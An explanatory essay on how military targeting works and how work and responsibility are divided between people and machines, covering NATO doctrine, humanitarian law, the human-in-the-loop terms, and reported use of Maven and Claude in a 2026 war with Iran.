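# People and machines in military targeting: how the work is divided and who is responsible

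## How a military target is chosen and who takes part

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, choose the means, carry out the attack and check what it did. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, a 2021 guide for commanders and their staffs, treats it as work for a whole headquarters, with the person who fires coming in near the end. Computers have been used in this work for decades, and their share of it has grown. Software now sifts surveillance data, proposes targets and estimates damage, and some weapons select and strike a target with no further human input. People still set the aims and deploy the machines. Whether that is enough to keep people responsible for what happens has long been disputed, and judging it requires knowing who does what in an ordinary strike.

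### A planned strike, step by step

Suppose an enemy force keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. Under NATO's model, a planned attack on the warehouse goes through six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes them, drawing on the doctrine and on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. The phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one. Other armed forces number the phases differently but take much the same steps.

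NATO sets its aims before it chooses particular targets. The North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, approves broad categories of target, such as air defences or military stores. The commander of the force turns this political guidance (often vague, in Ekelhof's account) into military objectives and constraints, including limits on harm to civilians.

Then intelligence analysts study how the enemy's supply system works and which parts of it matter, which can take many months. If the warehouse matters, target developers build a file that records what it is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and why that matters. Other staff check the file for errors and outdated information. The file then goes to a validation board, chaired by the commander or a delegate and attended by operations staff, intelligence staff and a legal adviser. The board asks whether an attack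 would serve the commander's objectives, whether it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force), and whether the sources are credible. A warehouse that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the commander sets conditions on when or how to strike it. A separate no-strike list holds places that law or policy protects.

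Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Most of the work of choosing a target is finished before anyone prepares a weapon.

In the third phase, specialists work out which weapon would achieve the intended effect and how many would be needed. They also produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the unintended deaths and destruction. Using a smaller bomb or striking at a different hour may lower the estimate. Its accuracy is limited by what the staff know about who is in and around the building.

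Legal review takes place at several points in the targeting process rather than in a separate phase. The legal adviser consults with the target developers, supports the validation board, and is involved again before the choice of weapon and the final approval. NATO also warns that calling something a "target" does not establish that attacking it is lawful. A legal assessment must precede every engagement, even when the target has been on the list for weeks. The adviser's role is to advise the commander, who makes the decision.

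In the fourth phase, the commander approves a prioritised list of targets, which serves as a formal order to the air, land or naval component to engage them. Authority to approve an engagement can be delegated down the chain of command, depending on the kind of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage. For targets that the doctrine classes as sensitive, the decision goes up to the alliance's strategic level or to national capitals.

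Planners in the air component repeat the earlier steps in finer detail and assign an aircraft. Its crew, or the operator if it is remotely piloted, finds the warehouse, fixes its position, tracks any movement, aims, attacks and takes a first look at the result. The crew or operator did not select the warehouse and may know little of the reasoning in the file, but they are often the last people who can notice that a bus has just parked outside.

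Assessment is the last step in the cycle. Staff measure the physical damage and its effect on the enemy, and the doctrine calls for a mechanism to track civilian casualties. Ekelhof notes that civilian harm from air attacks is not always apparent and may take an investigation on the ground to establish. Staff use the findings to help set the next round of objectives, so they cannot take uncounted deaths into account.

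### When the target appears suddenly

NATO calls the warehouse strike deliberate targeting. Suppose instead that a rocket launcher drives out of a wood and will be gone in twenty minutes. If planners had expected such a launcher, they may have prepared the strike and left only the time open. If not, the staff turn to dynamic targeting, which usually deals with whatever arises in the current 24-hour period. They still have to identify the launcher, validate it and rank it against other demands, but they work with the information they have and an aircraft diverted from another task. For the most urgent targets, the doctrine accepts that commanders may have to take more risk.

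When there is no time even for that, troops may engage under the rules of engagement alone. The doctrine's procedures do not cover self-defence or close combat, and an air-defence crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds to respond.

When a strike is not planned in advance, the months of study drop out first, then the board and most of the second opinions. The same two or three people may identify the target, judge the danger to civilians and order the shot. Such strikes are not rare. Ekelhof points out that states find it politically awkward to prepare target files on countries with which they are at peace. An alliance could therefore use up its prepared targets in the first days or weeks of a war and spend the rest of it mainly reacting. This accounts for much of the military demand for faster software.

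### The rules of law that govern an attack

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians. Its main rules on attacks are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I. The articles cited below follow the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States and Iran had signed but not ratified it, and Israel had not signed. The treaty's core duties still apply to these three states. Diakonia, an aid organisation, traces the duty of precaution to customary law as well as the treaty. Customary law arises from the general practice of states and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty.

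The rule of *distinction* requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only the military. Article 52 sets a double test for a building. By its nature, location, purpose or use it must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. The warehouse may pass on Monday and fail on Thursday, if the enemy has moved the rockets out and has no further use for it. In case of doubt, a house or a school counts as civilian, and so does a person. (Civilians lose their protection for such time as they take a direct part in the fighting.)

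*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, so a collateral damage estimate, which covers only the expected harm, cannot determine whether an attack is proportionate. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the actual civilian death toll does not by itself prove a breach or compliance.

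The rule of *precautions* matters most for the division of work between people and machines, because it comes closest to specifying who must act. Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. These duties depend on what a person does, whatever their rank. They plainly apply to the commander and, on a natural reading, to the staff who planned the strike. It is much less clear whether they apply to an analyst who wrote one page of the file, or an engineer who left the project years ago.

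The next clause of the article requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The clause does not assign this duty to anyone in particular, but in practice only someone who is watching and has the power to stop the attack can carry it out.

How much an attacker must check a target depends on what is "feasible", which NATO interprets as what is practicable in all the circumstances, on the information reasonably available at the time. A crew with twenty minutes therefore has to check less than a staff with three months. This is reasonable enough when the enemy's actions limit the time, but more troubling when the attacker chooses to limit it.

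### Where the machines come in

A decision-support system is a computerised tool that presents relevant information or proposes options, and leaves the decision to a person. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 ICRC report by Arthur Holland Michel with observations by the ICRC, covers a wide range of these systems. A simple one might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always give the same answer for the same figures. Systems built on machine learning derive their own rules from examples, and their users may be unable to tell why they produced a given output. Decision-support software can save a lot of time. In one experiment that Holland Michel cites, it cut a planning task from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

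Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, object to the word "support" because it implies that the tool strengthens the user's judgement, when in many instances the tool seems to weaken it. The objection is fair, but the term is established and can be used without that implication.

In the warehouse case, such a system could flag the building from the pattern of lorry traffic, suggest a munition, estimate the collateral damage, follow a vehicle on the day and compare images afterwards. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) identify present and near-future uses in every part of the cycle except the setting of overall aims, where they think the use of software is still mostly a hope.

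An autonomous weapon enters much later, when the mission is carried out, and does less. Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People decide in advance on a general description of the target, such as a certain type of radar within a certain area, but not on the particular radar. The weapon compares its sensor readings with that description and attacks what matches. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Whoever activates the weapon has to make the legal assessment beforehand and can't be sure that it will still hold when the weapon strikes.

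If a decision-support system labels a family car as a military vehicle, a person must accept the label and act on it before anyone is harmed. An autonomous weapon that makes the same error will attack the car unless something prevents it.

Decision-support tools differ from autonomous weapons, but the same equipment can sometimes serve as either. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. They add that an operator who passively approves every recommendation has turned a support tool into something close to an autonomous weapon. A person may have to approve each attack ("in the loop"), may only be able to stop one ("on the loop"), or may be unable to intervene at all ("off the loop"). Which of these applies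 depends as much on how a force sets up a system as on which system it bought.

Both kinds of system also involve people who never see a target file. Developers may decide years ahead what the software will treat as a launcher or a suspicious pattern of movement. Procurement officials choose which system to buy and what evidence to accept that it works. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. Blanchard and Bruun find it unsettled whether software that only makes recommendations needs one too, although the ICRC has argued that the duty covers tools built into weapon platforms and tools that influence how forces use their weapons.

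### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the strike goes ahead and kills a family who had moved into the back of the warehouse after the last surveillance flight. The question of who is responsible has at least four meanings here, and people often switch between them when they argue about military machines.

Anyone or anything that helped cause the deaths is causally responsible for them. This includes the pilot, the commander, the analyst, the engineer whose software flagged the building, and the software itself, much as a storm can be responsible for a shipwreck.

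A person can also be responsible by having a duty, as a night nurse is responsible for a ward. The planners and the commander had a duty to verify the target, and they had it before anything went wrong. They may have fulfilled that duty even if the family was killed.

To deserve blame for the deaths, a person must have done more than help cause them. Roughly, they must also have known, or been in a position to know, what was likely to happen, and been able to act otherwise. A pilot who relied on a carefully checked file helped cause the deaths but may not deserve blame for them. A staff officer who accepted month-old pictures without question may deserve a great deal of blame, even if they were never near the aircraft.

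Legal liability depends on what a court or other legal body can establish under its own rules, and it does not always match blame. Carelessness that everyone condemns may not be a crime, and a state may owe compensation for a strike even if no individual behaved badly.

When a machine is added to the targeting cycle, the people involved are still among the causes of the outcome, and the machine becomes another. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements about an attack, and that neither they nor their commanders can transfer responsibility for those judgements to a computer program. It also acknowledges that the way these systems work, and the way people use them, may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. Blanchard and Bruun describe a related "many hands problem", in which a system's behaviour reflects the choices of many people at many stages of its life.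 A named officer can therefore still formally hold a duty but no longer have the knowledge and time needed to carry it out. This leaves open which of the four kinds of responsibility remains, and who holds it, when machines take over steps at which a person used to check.

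## The possible divisions of work between people and machines

People who argue about military machines usually describe a person as in, on or off "the loop". These terms are handy, but each covers arrangements in which people do very different amounts of the work.

### Where the loop terms come from

The term "loop" comes from engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and then measures again. A driver who keeps a car at a steady speed by watching the dial and moving the pedal does the same kind of job, and so is part of the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, finds the phrase in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli adds that many people now connect it with the fighter pilot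 John Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle, although the engineering use is older.

Military planners were using the term "on the loop" by 2009, when the US Air Force published a plan for its drones up to 2047. Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions* quotes the plan's forecast that people would increasingly monitor certain decisions from "on the loop" instead of being in it.

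Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* defined three terms for human involvement in a weapon's use of force. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop (or off it), it can select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction.

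The simplest way to tell whether a person is in, on or off the loop is by what happens if they do nothing. If they are in the loop, there is no attack, whereas if they are on the loop, the attack goes ahead. If they are off the loop, nobody can affect the attack any longer, whether they act or not.

"On the loop" is the loosest of the terms, since it may mean that the operator can stop the shot about to be fired or only the ones after it. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* reports a definition by the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz under which the weapon can fire without approval and the human can stop future firing. Human Rights Watch (2013) counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the person on the loop has such limited supervision that they are effectively out of the loop.

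Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which loop one means. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. The driver is in the loop if it means driving the car, but on the loop if it means controlling speed and distance, which the driver only watches. Views differ on weapons too. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, an American writer on national security law, holds that a human is always in the loop, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. The two could therefore classify the same drone differently.

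### Scales with more steps

Engineers had a finer scale long before the military debate began. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten levels of automation in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level one the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level two the computer lists the options, at level three it suggests one, and at level four it selects one, which the person may or may not use. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it tells the person what it is going to do in plenty of time for the person to stop it.

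From level seven to level ten the computer does the whole job. The levels differ mainly in whether the person is then told everything, only what they ask about, or only what the computer is set to report. At level ten the computer also determines whether to do the job at all. The loop terms don't cover what the person is told afterwards, although a staff that never hears what a weapon hit can't assess the strike or correct the next one.

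Sheridan and two colleagues revised the scale in 2000, replacing "plenty of time" at level six with a restricted time to veto. They also applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system can therefore be almost fully automatic at finding vehicles and entirely manual at firing on them.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey adapted this research to weapons. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, applies it to the supervision of weapons, and Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, sets out five levels:

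1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey calls the first level ideal and thinks the second could be acceptable if the person really deliberates. He rejects the other three. He objects to the third because people tend to accept what a machine suggests (automation bias). The first three levels all put a human in the loop, so the term "human in the loop" covers both the arrangement he considers ideal and one he thinks nobody should use.

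His first level is demanding because it requires full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, which an artillery crew firing over a hill at coordinates on a card has never had. The scale describes the options well, but a fair judgement of any machine has to compare it with what soldiers did before they had it, as well as with the ideal.

### Who writes the rules

These scales focus on the moments around an attack. Sean Welsh, in The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, points out that somebody or something also has to make the rules a weapon follows about whom, where and how to fight. He calls this rule-making the policy loop. The weapon applies the rules in the firing loop, when it selects and engages a target.

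A person can be in the firing loop but not the policy loop, or the reverse. When the Patriot is in manual mode, people are in both loops, because they also program its targeting rules. People are in the policy loop of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, but they are only on its firing loop, because it can fire by itself unless someone presses an abort button. Welsh would allow this arrangement when incoming fire leaves no time for approval. He would ban any weapon that makes its own targeting rules with no human review.

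The line is harder to draw for software that learns from examples. Suppose engineers choose thousands of labelled pictures of military trucks to train a program, and an official approves it after seeing its test results. Neither the engineers nor the official can state the rule it uses to tell a truck from a bus. They are in the policy loop in the sense that they approved a rule, even though they could not read it.

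### Five ways to guard a crossroads

Suppose a brigade wants to stop ammunition from reaching the enemy's guns. The trucks carrying it have to pass a crossroads outside a village. At dusk four vehicles approach it, about six minutes away. Three are army trucks. The fourth is a dairy lorry of the same make and a similar green, stuck behind them.

When people do all the work, a soldier might watch drone footage of four trucks and notice that the last one is a tanker and keeps falling behind. She tells the duty officer, who waits until the tanker turns off and then orders a gun crew to fire. This is how the arrangement works at its best, but the soldier may miss the tanker if she is tired or watching a different road.

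If software instead watches twenty drones at once, it can give the officer a list: four military trucks, with confidence scores of 94, 93, 91 and 78 per cent. He has about two minutes. The brigade can now cover roads that nobody had time to watch before, and the officer can still open the pictures and ask why the last score is low. But he starts from the software's claim that there are four military trucks, not from a picture as the soldier did. The list also leaves out any vehicles the software missed. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal from the US Army War College, observe that only analysts who spot-check the images without any cue from the software can catch those.

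The brigade could go further and let the weapon fire on all four vehicles after twenty seconds unless an operator presses a button to stop it. If he is busy with another alert, the weapon destroys the dairy lorry. To prevent this, he has to become sure enough to intervene before the time runs out. Under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, and Sharkey objects to veto arrangements partly because they undermine presumptions of this kind.

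If jamming makes a radio link impossible, a commander might send up four loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until they find a target and dive on it. Before launch, she limits them to heavy military trucks within a kilometre of a crossroads, between six and seven in the evening. Without a link, nobody sees a dairy lorry enter the area, so whether they hit it depends on their sensors and on what the commander found out beforehand. If her staff had learned that the lorry set out at half past six, she could have started the hour at seven.

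In the last arrangement, the munitions get their targets from another machine. An intelligence program combines satellite pictures with phone signals, lists any heavy vehicle that has stopped at the enemy's depot as military, and sends its position straight to the munitions. The dairy lorry is on the list because it delivered milk to the depot that morning. One team wrote the depot rule months ago to help analysts decide what to look at. Another team connected the munitions and assumed that somebody was checking the list. Each choice may have seemed reasonable to the team that made it.

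| Arrangement | Finds | Identifies | Chooses | Approves | Fires | Can stop it, and in what time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Soldier | Soldier and officer | Officer | Officer | Gun crew | Officer or crew, about six minutes |
| Machine proposes, person decides | Software | Software; officer may check | Officer, from the list | Officer | Gun crew | Officer, about two minutes |
| Machine decides, person may veto | Software | Software | Software | Nobody; silence counts as consent | Weapon | Operator, twenty seconds |
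| Machine alone within human limits | Munition | Munition | Munition | Commander, for a type of target, before launch | Munition | Nobody after launch |
| Machine alone, targets from another machine | Intelligence program | Intelligence program | Intelligence program | Commander, for the arrangement as a whole | Munition | Nobody after launch |

In the usual terms, the first two arrangements have a person in the loop, the third has a person on the loop, and the last two have neither. In all five, people set the aim and put the equipment in place.

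### When the human role changes during use

A force can use more than one arrangement. Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller that sets the number of human checks for each target, based on the software's confidence in its identification and the level of risk the commander chooses to accept. Each input can be low, moderate or high, and a rule sets the amount of human involvement for each of the nine combinations. People verify every stage if both inputs are low, but if both are high they verify only the last stage, the decision to fire, which always stays with a person.

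The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. For example, a dial setting of 33 out of 100 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high. Four of the nine rules then apply, each with a quarter of the weight, and the controller averages the results. This avoids a sudden jump in oversight when a score moves by one point.

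Lowrance and colleagues left the testing for later. The weak point is the confidence score, because nothing guarantees that it will drop when an input does not resemble the classifier's training examples. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers are likely to make mistakes on such inputs. If the dairy lorry scored 94, the controller could remove the early human check for the only vehicle that needed it.

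Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose that legal rules set the level of human control. Their "if-then" rules would determine which of five levels (Sharkey's, slightly modified) each use requires, based on the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task. One rule might require a person to deliberate over every target near a village, while another might require only that a person be able to veto an attack when a ship is defending itself against missiles. Commanders would have to follow these rules, whereas the controller lets them choose the level themselves.

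An operator's role sometimes changes because the radio link fails. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones' software could adjust their flight and keep them going after they lost the signal. The same article says that the maker of the Altius drone markets it as having an operator on the loop. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator in practice makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

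### Cases that fit the labels badly

A landmine is off the loop, since nobody approves the explosion or can cancel it. Its target is whatever presses on it hard enough. The same label covers both a mine that stays live for decades and a munition that searches one crossroads for one hour. Some mines can be either fired by a soldier over a wire or set off by a tripwire, so the human role can be at either end of the scale even when the explosive is the same.

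The fire-and-forget missile is harder to classify because it meets two definitions at once. A soldier picks out a tank, locks the missile on to it and launches. The soldier is in the loop because they approved the attack, but also off the loop because nobody can intervene after launch. Under American policy, the classification depends on who selected the target. According to *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which Watts submitted to a British parliamentary committee, the policy classes homing munitions as semi-autonomous because they are meant to engage only particular targets or specific groups of targets.

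The difficulty is then what "select" means. Gubrud (2015) asks whether it means a commander's decision, an operator's command, or a system reporting some targets and receiving a "Go". In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it isn't clear whether a person selected those targets or only the original formation.

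An officer who approves a list of ten target vehicles in a minute has an average of six seconds for each, but is still a "human in the loop" for all of them. DiNapoli criticizes the term partly because it sets no minimum for what the person contributes, so it applies even if they aren't paying attention. He cites three American law professors who found nine different jobs that a human in the loop may do, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, carrying the liability, and simply being there.

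The commander who spent a week studying the crossroads before she launched the munitions is off the loop, but she may have put far more judgement into the attack than that officer did. She has also given up the chance to notice the dairy lorry, which he still has, and neither label records this trade-off.

### Autonomy as a feature of the whole arrangement

In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, who study how people and technology work together, sought to strengthen the case against automating weapons by broadening the debate. They argued that autonomy arises from a whole configuration of people, equipment and procedures rather than from the weapon alone, and that responsibility must be understood within that configuration too. The crossroads example supports this. The munition is the same in the last two arrangements, but what it can do to a dairy lorry depends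 on the information it receives. An officer with twenty seconds is also less able to act responsibly than the same officer with six minutes.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, uses the term "distributed agency" for a capacity to decide and act that lies in the relations between people and machines. Practices differ in how much they leave to human judgement and how much to the machine. The machine's share is partly human, because people chose and labelled the data.

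Bode also criticises dividing work by listing what people do better and what machines do better. This method wrongly assumes that a task stays the same when a machine takes it over. An operator who used to search for vehicles and now watches a machine search has a different job, and research on vigilance has shown that people do that job badly.

The obvious objection is that if the configuration killed the dairy driver, a defence lawyer could argue that no person in it did. A court can't try a configuration, and Bode herself says that law must be addressed to humans and that distributed agency adds to the worry about gaps in responsibility.

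Looking at the whole system usually turns up more people to question, and it need not excuse those already under suspicion. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, the Navy investigated and blamed the crew, and later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. A narrow view of the accident had protected the people who developed and introduced that system, and they faced no known consequences.

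The reply is sound but incomplete. A wider inquiry can find who contributed, but it can't establish who had which duty unless someone assigned the duties beforehand. Bode proposes that armed forces map how people and machines interact in each function, judge which arrangements they can accept, and write guidelines from the result. She suggests that a large machine share may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. For the crossroads, the objection stands unless such a map names the person who reviews the depot rule before it feeds into a weapon.

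### Which criticisms apply to which systems

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military systems by what they do. Their types include systems that process intelligence and recommend targets, weapons that act alone only in the last stretch of flight, swarms, and systems for logistics and office work. They argue that a criticism of one type does not always apply to another, and that debates about "military AI" in general therefore go wrong.

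When software proposes a list of targets, an officer may accept it too readily. This concern doesn't apply in the same way to munitions that search for targets on their own, because they give nobody a list to accept. With those munitions, the concern is that the facts may change after launch, and an officer watching a live picture is much better placed to deal with that. Some criticisms apply to both kinds of system. For example, poor training data can mislead a program that writes lists as well as one that steers a munition, and when one program uses the other's output, the faults of both affect the strike.

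Wood and colleagues concentrate on systems and, to save space, set aside how forces deploy them. They acknowledge that people can rarely tell from the system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on use usually matter more. If a critic names the exact model of munition but leaves out the one-hour limit or the feed from the depot program, readers still cannot tell whether the criticism is right.

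## When a machine recommends targets and a person approves them

American policy still requires people to select every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), so when software proposes a target, an attack goes ahead only if an officer approves it. How well that approval works as a check depends on the conditions under which the officer gives it.

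### What makes an approval a decision

The officer needs at least five things to decide on a target rather than just sign for it. She needs to see the evidence behind the recommendation, including the original pictures and intercepts, their dates, and the label the software derived from them. She needs enough time to examine this evidence and the competence to judge it, which includes knowing what kinds of picture the software tends to get wrong. She also needs the authority to refuse and a realistic chance to use it. An officer may have that authority on paper but know that anyone who refuses twice in a shift will have to explain it to a colonel who tracks the number of strikes.

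A rough test of an officer's approval is to ask what she would have done if the software had been wrong, for example if it had marked a clinic instead of a fuel depot. If she would have approved that target too, her approval made no difference to who was attacked, although her name is on the order.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that an officer approves recommendations without checking them. If the software is right 98 times in 100, a careful officer will approve about 98 of its recommendations. Her review should be judged by how many of the wrong ones she rejects, and a force can only learn that if it finds out which ones were wrong.

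Some of what the person approving a target needs to know may not be in the system. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a British division of labour in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. In the article's example, the force can lawfully kill an enemy commander, but he is in secret talks about a ceasefire. An officer could check every picture of his compound without learning about the talks.

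### How Maven turns data into a recommendation

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for this work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes it using public demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the system. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested.

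Suppose a mobile missile launcher is standing in the yard of a cement works. Maven first gathers what sensors and reports have captured about the yard. Drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents come in different formats, and Maven puts them on a single map. Analysts used to consult several unconnected systems, sometimes working from printouts. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024.

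Next, computer-vision programs search the images for objects they have been trained to recognise. When a program detects the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, with a label that an analyst can confirm or correct. People could not search all this material themselves. An official of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images.

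Maven cross-references the launcher and its other detections with military databases and open sources, and press accounts describe it as ranking the resulting targets by importance. A recommendation algorithm then lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher, ordered by such things as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems.

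A newer layer uses large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. An analyst can ask one what has changed around the cement works this week. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that these models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action. This layer has used Claude, a model made by Anthropic.

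Before the launcher reaches the approving officer, software has already determined much of what she will see. She can't reconsider a vehicle that the software missed, and she may never get to one that it listed on page nine. War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap". The same map can also show an old database entry and a picture taken this morning, so the dates need to be where she will notice them.

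Defenders of such a system have a good case that it can improve on earlier methods. It shows civilian populations and friendly forces on the same screen as the target, and it spares analysts much tedious work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Whether the officer benefits depends on how the force uses the time it saves. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that was known for its efficiency. The Corps's cell had about 20 people, while the older one had the help of more than 2,000. If Cukor's remark held for those 2,000, the 3 per cent of their time spent on analysis equalled the full-time work of 60 analysts. A cell of 20 that did no collection would still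 do only a third as much analysis. The percentages are a colonel's recollection and therefore weak evidence, but they show how a cut in staff can use up the time that software frees. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives figures for speed and staffing and none for how often the targets were wrong.

### The war with Iran

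The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Official statements about the software have been brief. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video message quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), drawing on Central Command, reports that they hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within about a week. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that on 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days. Senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

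Press reports based on unnamed sources make stronger claims, especially about Claude. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, relays a *Washington Post* report that Maven, with Claude, suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Defense One disputes this description of Claude's role. Citing the *Economist* journalist Shashank Joshi, it describes Claude as an interface that helps Maven's other models work together and does not itself recommend targets.

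The two accounts may be compatible, since the *Post* was describing the combined system. The difference matters less to the approving officer than it seems, because if a language model summarises the evidence on a target that another program found, she relies partly on that summary. If the summary omits a date or uses a confident phrase, that could lead her to approve the target.

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon drop contract terms restricting Claude's use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reports that the military was still using Claude when the war began.

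Maven's contribution to the pace of the strikes is uncertain. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Cooper called the effort nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, long before Maven. These comparisons are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things. Al-Monitor says it "can be assumed" that Maven played a central role, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

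### How many minutes a reviewer has

War on the Rocks divides the first day by its 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. That would be right if a single desk, staffed day and night, approved every target in turn. With more desks, the calculation is:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each is on duty ÷ targets

The table below assumes that every reviewer spends an entire 12-hour shift, or 720 minutes, on review. The staff sizes are illustrative, not Central Command's reported numbers. The smaller daily totals, 300 to 500, are the CSIS range for the pace after three weeks, as cited by Al-Monitor.

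| Reviewers per day | 1,000 targets | 500 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one desk, day and night) | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 2.4 hours | 4 hours |

Fourteen minutes may be enough to check whether a radar station has moved since last week, but it is very little time to work out who lives next door to a target.

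The average time per target also hides bottlenecks. Suppose every target needs a lawyer's opinion and four lawyers cover the day. Each lawyer has under three minutes per target, even if a team of a hundred analysts has spent an hour on every file.

The biggest thing the table leaves out is work done before the war. Staff can spend months on a target's file, as Ekelhof's account of deliberate targeting shows. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets came from such files and needed only a five-minute check that nothing had changed. Twenty reviewers would spend 4,000 of their 14,400 minutes on those, leaving 52 minutes for each of the other 200. The first day would then look much less hurried, provided five minutes is enough to discover that a building has changed hands. Defense One takes the strike on a school in Minab as a sign that Maven moved targets along faster than people could validate them.

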